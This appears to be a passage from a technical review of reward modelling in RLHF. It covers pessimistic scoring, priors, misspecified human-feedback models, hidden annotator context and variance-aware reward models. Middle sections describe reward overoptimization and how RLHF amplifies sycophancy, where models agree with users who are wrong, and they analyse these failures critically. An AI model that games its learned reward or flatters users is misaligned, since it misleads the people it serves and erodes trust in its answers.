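Coste and colleagues chose their scoring rules by intuition. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from an imaginary adversary who may replace the posterior $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The adversary minimizes

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)$$

and the lowest value it can reach is the pessimistic reward:

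$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and $\tilde r$ is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary can make any change, and $\tilde r$ approaches the minimum. For a Gaussian posterior, $\tilde r$ is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the mean minus the variance penalty.

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a reward of 3 and two give it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the minimum is −1. With $\beta=1$,

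$$\tilde r=-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-3}+0.2\,e^{1}\big)\approx0.54$$

The adversary has raised the weight on −1 from 20 per cent to 93 per cent. The sample variance is 2.84, so the Gaussian version gives $2.2-1.42=0.78$. (Coste and colleagues divide by the number of members instead of one fewer, which gives 0.92.)

| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
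| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.0 |

The Gaussian version and the exact formula agree when $\beta$ is large. When $\beta$ is small, the Gaussian version falls far below −1, the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. They also set $\beta$ equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, which leaves one less setting to tune, but they note that the two values can differ.

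If all ten members share the error and score the response 3, the mean, the minimum and both pessimistic versions are all 3 for any $\beta$.

### What it means that pessimism works

A Bayesian with the right prior wouldn't be pessimistic. Suppose the alternative to the disputed response is a familiar one that all ten members score at 1. The disputed response has a higher mean, and if the posterior is right, choosing it gains 1.2 on average. The pessimistic rule with $\beta=1$ selects the familiar response and loses that gain. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version of their formula, which assumes that $e^{r/\beta}$ is the probability that a response counts as optimal. This version reverses both signs in the formula and raises the disputed response's score to 2.78, but the plain mean is still the right score for maximizing expected reward.

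When pessimism beats the mean, as it did with flipped labels, a bad prior could be the reason. In the earlier example with 10,000 options, the winning score was 12.8, with a noise variance of 25. A learner with a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally plausible, would take 12.8 as its posterior mean. Subtracting half the variance lowers that to 0.3. An ordinary option that scores 4 has a noise variance of only 0.25, so the same penalty lowers it to 3.9, and the learner picks the ordinary option. With the right prior, the posterior means are 0.5 and 3.2, which gives the same ranking without a penalty.

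In this case, the penalty is a crude substitute for the shrinkage that the prior should have supplied. A prior pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, while a penalty always lowers them. A noisy option that scores 0 should stay at 0, but the penalty lowers it to −12.5. If the familiar options are all bad, a pessimistic learner will pick one of them over an unfamiliar option that is probably average.

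A flat prior is only one possible fault. Five networks are a rough sample of a posterior, and the flipped labels broke the observation model. The success of pessimism is therefore indirect evidence of a fault in the prior, the observation model or the approximation, but it doesn't identify which. Coste and colleagues also tested against only one gold reward, which weakens the evidence.

Defenders of pessimism can reply that nobody has the right prior over human preferences, so it doesn't matter what a Bayesian with that prior would do. The adversary in the derivation represents this doubt, and pessimism guards against the prior being wrong. Pessimism also seems to sacrifice little performance in practice. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the conservative rules matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of the KL penalty.

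This is a good reason to use pessimism, but it protects only against errors on which the members disagree. The KL divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives any weight to a reward that $p$ rules out, so the adversary can only reweight scores that the members gave. Penalizing disagreement therefore does not protect a developer who doubts the prior because the members may all be wrong together.

### Gaussian processes and networks under equal pressure

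Researchers would have to fit a Gaussian process and an ensemble of networks to the same comparisons, and optimize against both equally hard, to see whether the Gaussian process would flag more of these errors. Wulfmeier and colleagues came close when they compared GPIRL with a network in grid worlds, but they didn't vary the strength of the optimization, and neither method used a variance.

None of the language-model studies discussed here compares how well Gaussian-process (GP) and neural reward models' uncertainty estimates catch the errors that optimization finds. *RewardUQ* comes closest because it includes a Bayesian output layer, which is a GP on the network's features, but it includes no GP with a separately chosen kernel and no optimization. Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues optimized against their reward models, but tested only neural networks.

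A direct test would be to fit a GP to a pretrained model's frozen features, fine-tune an ensemble from the same model on the same comparisons, and run best-of-$n$ with both on the same responses. If the GP's variance were high on the overrated responses and the ensemble's were low, the ensemble would be a poor approximation to the posterior. If both were low, the more likely cause would be the shared features or the comparisons.

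## Whether the fault lies in the model of human feedback

When every member of an ensemble gives the same bad response a high score, the error may come from the comparisons. All the learners described so far assume a rule linking a person's reward to their answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls an error in that rule behavioural misspecification. It uses "statistical misspecification" only for function classes that can't represent their target. A broader class of rewards can fix statistical misspecification, but it can also worsen the effects of a wrong rule.

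### How a broader class does harm

Suppose a person likes chocolate cake more than lemon cake, but also tends to take whichever cake comes second. Being chocolate adds 1 to the log-odds that a cake is chosen, and coming second adds 2. A waiter repeatedly offers one of each in random order. The person takes the chocolate cake 95 per cent of the time when it comes second and 27 per cent of the time when it comes first.

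Two learners assume the person is a noisy maximizer. One can represent only rewards for flavour, and the other can also represent rewards for position.

| Reward class | Learned reward | Choices predicted correctly | Which it ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flavour only | Chocolate +0.45 | 61% | Chocolate served first |
| Flavour and position | Chocolate +1, second +2 | 84% | Lemon served second |

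The broader class predicts much better, including on new choices, so a developer would pick it. But if taking the second cake is only a habit, the reward inferred with this class includes the habit as a value, and more data strengthens that inference. The narrow class gives a better reward because it happens to leave out the habit and keep the flavour, which nobody could rely on in general.

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong, is a real case of this kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a bias in annotators' preferences can enter a Bradley-Terry reward and grow under optimization. To a first approximation, optimization increases agreement when agreeing responses have a higher average learned reward than the others, and reduces it when they have a lower one. Suppose 30 per cent of the starting policy's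 responses agree with the user, and each of these scores 0.5 higher than the rest. Weighting responses by $e^{4r}$ multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, and the share rises to 76 per cent. In their experiments such gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in the raters' state can also bias a reward model.

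### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain why a learner can't work out from behaviour alone which of a person's tendencies are habits. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is the reward and the planner $p$ turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

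Take a simpler person who always chooses the second cake. At least five pairs produce this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What a helper should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Take the second cake whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking the second cake | The second cake |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking the second cake | The first cake |
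| Take the second cake out of habit | 1 for chocolate | Chocolate |
| Take the second cake out of habit | −1 for chocolate | Lemon |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate. They can be built for any policy and contain no insight into the person. All five pairs make identical predictions, so watching the person choose more cakes can't change their relative probabilities.

A universal prior over planner-reward pairs favours simple explanations, but degenerate pairs can be nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running a pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. If those steps add at most 20 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 20 bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also adds only a few bits, so a reasonable reward and its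 exact opposite have about the same complexity.

That alone doesn't show that the prior would favour a degenerate pair. Even a 20-bit difference in length makes one pair about a million times as probable as the other, and the reasonable pair could be the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the reasonable pair to be longer, which they argue for but label a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify the exact size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so the policy alone doesn't seem to settle which explanation is reasonable.

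I find the conjecture plausible, and it has severe consequences. If the reasonable pair is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, it starts about $10^{30}$ to one behind. In the example in the background section, 57 comparisons made up a deficit of a billion to one because the two rewards predicted different answers. Observing behaviour doesn't help here, because the pairs all predict the same behaviour. Penalizing long running times doesn't help either, because the degenerate pairs can run almost as fast as the policy.

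Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that it can't infer from behaviour. These might come from the process that produces the behaviour. Two poker players may make the same call, one to win money and the other to lose it to someone they like, and the steps of their reasoning would show the difference. But an observer would first have to know what each step in a person's brain represents.

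In practice, reward learners avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance, usually as a noisy maximizer. That choice is also a normative assumption, and the cake example shows what can happen when it is wrong.

### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how wrong the fixed planner can be. They give the learner unlimited data from a person who doesn't follow the assumed model, and ask whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one. They also apply a stricter test, which is whether both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

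| Assumed model | Best policies stay right if | Order of all policies stays right if |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy maximizer | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | A condition with no simple description holds | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |
| Perfect maximizer | No error is tolerated | No error is tolerated |

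On the first test, the noisy maximizer model allows a person to make mistakes of any size and pattern as long as the best action remains the most common one in each situation. The cake eater fails this condition because they choose lemon more often than chocolate when chocolate comes first.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The reason is that behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined. For a person with discount factor $\gamma$, adding

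$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ changes nothing, whatever the function $\Phi$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value of $\Phi(s')$ could be 1,000 and the person would act the same. At a discount factor of 0.98, the same term includes an extra $0.01\,\Phi(s')$, which is a bonus of 10 for reaching $s'$. A small error in the discount factor can therefore produce a large error in the reward. A wrong model of the environment causes a similar problem.

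In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far a learned reward is from the true reward on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the learned reward about 0.5 from the true one, and a tiny change in the observed policy can put it almost 1 away.

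These are worst cases, and the second is less alarming than it sounds. Someone who barely prefers chocolate might choose it 50.5 per cent of the time. If the learner's data show 49.5 per cent, it infers the opposite preference. On this scale that is a complete reversal, even though the person hardly cares. The discount result is more worrying because it can affect strong preferences.

Restricting the class of rewards can reduce the damage from a wrong model of human feedback. Skalse and Abate note that their results depend on pairs of rewards that agree under one discount factor and differ greatly under another, and that a restricted class might exclude such pairs. But the class would also have to contain the true reward, which is hard to ensure. According to the 2022 paper, if the true reward very probably belongs to some set, and the learner picks a reward from that set whenever one fits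 the data, the assumed model only has to be robust within the set. A good prior can therefore partly make up for a wrong observation model, but a class that admits every reward does not provide this protection.

Results for typical errors are milder. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an empirical study in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the expert's behaviour exactly fits some reward close to the true one. The learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does. For example, if the expert is three times as consistent as the learner assumes, the learned reward is three times too large but ranks everything correctly.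 But the assumption rules out the hardest cases, since a habit like taking the second cake may not fit any reward close to the true one.

### When annotators differ in ways the model can't see

Comparisons for language models usually come from many people, but the reward model sees only the prompt and the responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, instructions and mood.

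They proved that a Bradley-Terry score fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats another option. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and lets each option have any score.

In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 70 per cent of users have high incomes and 30 per cent have low incomes, and each user always chooses the option with the higher utility. The table gives invented utilities for three kinds of content. The wins column shows the average share of comparisons each option wins against the other two.

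| Content | High-income utility | Low-income utility | Average utility | Wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 1 | 10 | 3.7 | 30% | 0.00 |
| Essay tips | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 85% | 1.82 |
| Campus photos | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 35% | 0.16 |

Grant information has the highest average utility but the lowest score. A comparison records only which option a user prefers, so a low-income student who badly needs the grant counts no more than a high-income student who mildly prefers photos. The score can also go against the majority. If 35 per cent of users had low incomes, grant information would score higher than photos, although the other 65 per cent would still prefer photos.

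No learner can recover average utility from these comparisons. If grant information were worth 5 to low-income students instead of 10, its average utility would be 2.2, below that of essay tips, but every user would give the same answers as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds for comparison data in general. A broader class of rewards can't help, because their theorem already allows every possible score. An ensemble wouldn't show the problem either, because with enough data all its members would converge to the same scores.

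The simple model's score ranks options by average utility if differences between users add the same kind of random variation to every option's utility. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because the variation is concentrated in one option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied real data in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to defeat safety training, a reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 52.4 per cent of the time after training on the helpfulness half, 3.7 per cent after training on the harmlessness half and 25.1 per cent after training on both. They then trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the bottom 1 per cent of that distribution. In one version this cut the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent without changing accuracy on helpfulness.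 The spread of the distribution represents disagreement in the labels, which more data wouldn't remove, so it isn't epistemic uncertainty.

### Letting the noise vary between responses

A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement about a pair only by bringing the two scores closer together. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead, so that

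$$P(1\text{ over }2)=\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

Comparisons can't fully determine the model's means and standard deviations. The zero point is arbitrary, as in an ordinary reward model, and multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model may therefore learn values that are hard to interpret. When Fang and colleagues trained it on comparisons alone, the means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

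Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for single responses, called anchors. The labels record whether a response's quality is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and above a high threshold $\tau_2$, which amounts to rating it bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of passing each threshold, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

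Suppose a response passes a threshold at −1 84 per cent of the time and a threshold at 1 50 per cent of the time. The corresponding normal quantiles are $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so the standard deviation is $s=2$ and the mean is $r=1$. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave the comparisons unchanged, but the response would then pass the thresholds 77 and 60 per cent of the time, so the original pass rates rule out the doubled values.

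With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset, anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7 per cent for the ordinary model to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent. Predicting a variance without anchors gave 73.2 per cent. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, one of the anchored versions scored slightly lower than the ordinary model, at 58.2 per cent compared with 59.3. When the researchers optimized a policy with reinforcement learning, the anchored models stayed stable, but gold rewards soon fell with the model that predicted a variance without anchors.

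These results don't show that fixing the scale caused the improvement. The anchor labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, so the anchored models, unlike the baselines, also learned from a stronger judge. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary reward model trained on the same extra labels in some other form.

The method also assumes that each response's quality has a bell-shaped distribution. In the grant example, with thresholds of 1.5 and 2.5, grant information exceeds both thresholds for the same 30 per cent of users, so $z_1=z_2$ and the formula divides by zero. Anchors can show that people disagree strongly about this option, but not whether it is worth 5 or 10 to those who need it.

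Pan and colleagues avoid the scale problem by training on numerical ratings. They treat the width of each predicted range as noise in the reward, and give uncertain responses less influence during reinforcement learning. If people use the scale in the same way, ratings can recover average utility, because a least-squares fit converges to the average. But Pan and colleagues use the median as the reward, and the median user in the grant example gives grant information a 1.

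### The case for a simple noise model

Still, a rich reward class with a simple noise model has worked well in practice. Liu and colleagues got the best results in their comparison by fitting the plain logistic loss to 26 million pairs, and Christiano and colleagues taught a robot a backflip with a noise model that only added random mistakes. The theory partly explains this. A noisy maximizer's best policies stay the same under many kinds of mistake, and the Bradley-Terry score ranks options correctly when the noise affects all of them alike.

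Overoptimization also appears in experiments with noiseless labels. These labels break the Bradley-Terry rule, but they all follow one ranking. The Borda count gives that same ranking, and with enough evenly spread comparisons the fitted score would rank the options correctly. Overoptimization in these experiments must therefore involve limited data, the prior, the reward class or the approximation. I take this as conclusive evidence that errors in feedback aren't the whole cause.

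It gives little evidence about how much they contribute when real people give the answers. The runs in which Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random don't settle this either. With random flips, the better response still wins three times out of four, so enough data would restore the right order, but a bias towards agreement or confident language wouldn't average out.

### An experiment to separate the two faults

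Researchers could generate two sets of labels from a known gold reward. One would follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. The other would include a planted bias, such as a bonus for length, tuned so that both sets disagree with the gold ranking equally often. They would train the same reward models on each set, optimize against them until the gold reward fell, and then collect new labels of the same kind on the optimized responses. If the fault lies in the prior and the reward model class contains the true reward, enough new labels should correct the scores. If the fault lies in the feedback model, the new labels would repeat the error, and a broader class would fit that error more closely.

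With real people there is no gold reward, but researchers could ask two groups to compare the optimized responses with ordinary ones. One group would work under the same conditions as the original annotators, while the other would have expert knowledge, search tools and plenty of time. The table gives hypothetical rates at which each group prefers the optimized response.

| Reward model's prediction | Original conditions | Careful judges | Likely fault |
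|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 55% | Prior, reward class or too little data |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | Feedback |
| 90% | 70% | 40% | Both |

In the first row, the reward model fails to predict the preferences even of the people it learned from. In the second, it predicts their preferences correctly, but they prefer responses that careful judges reject. The test needs only a few hundred comparisons, but it assumes that careful judgements are closer to what people value. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.
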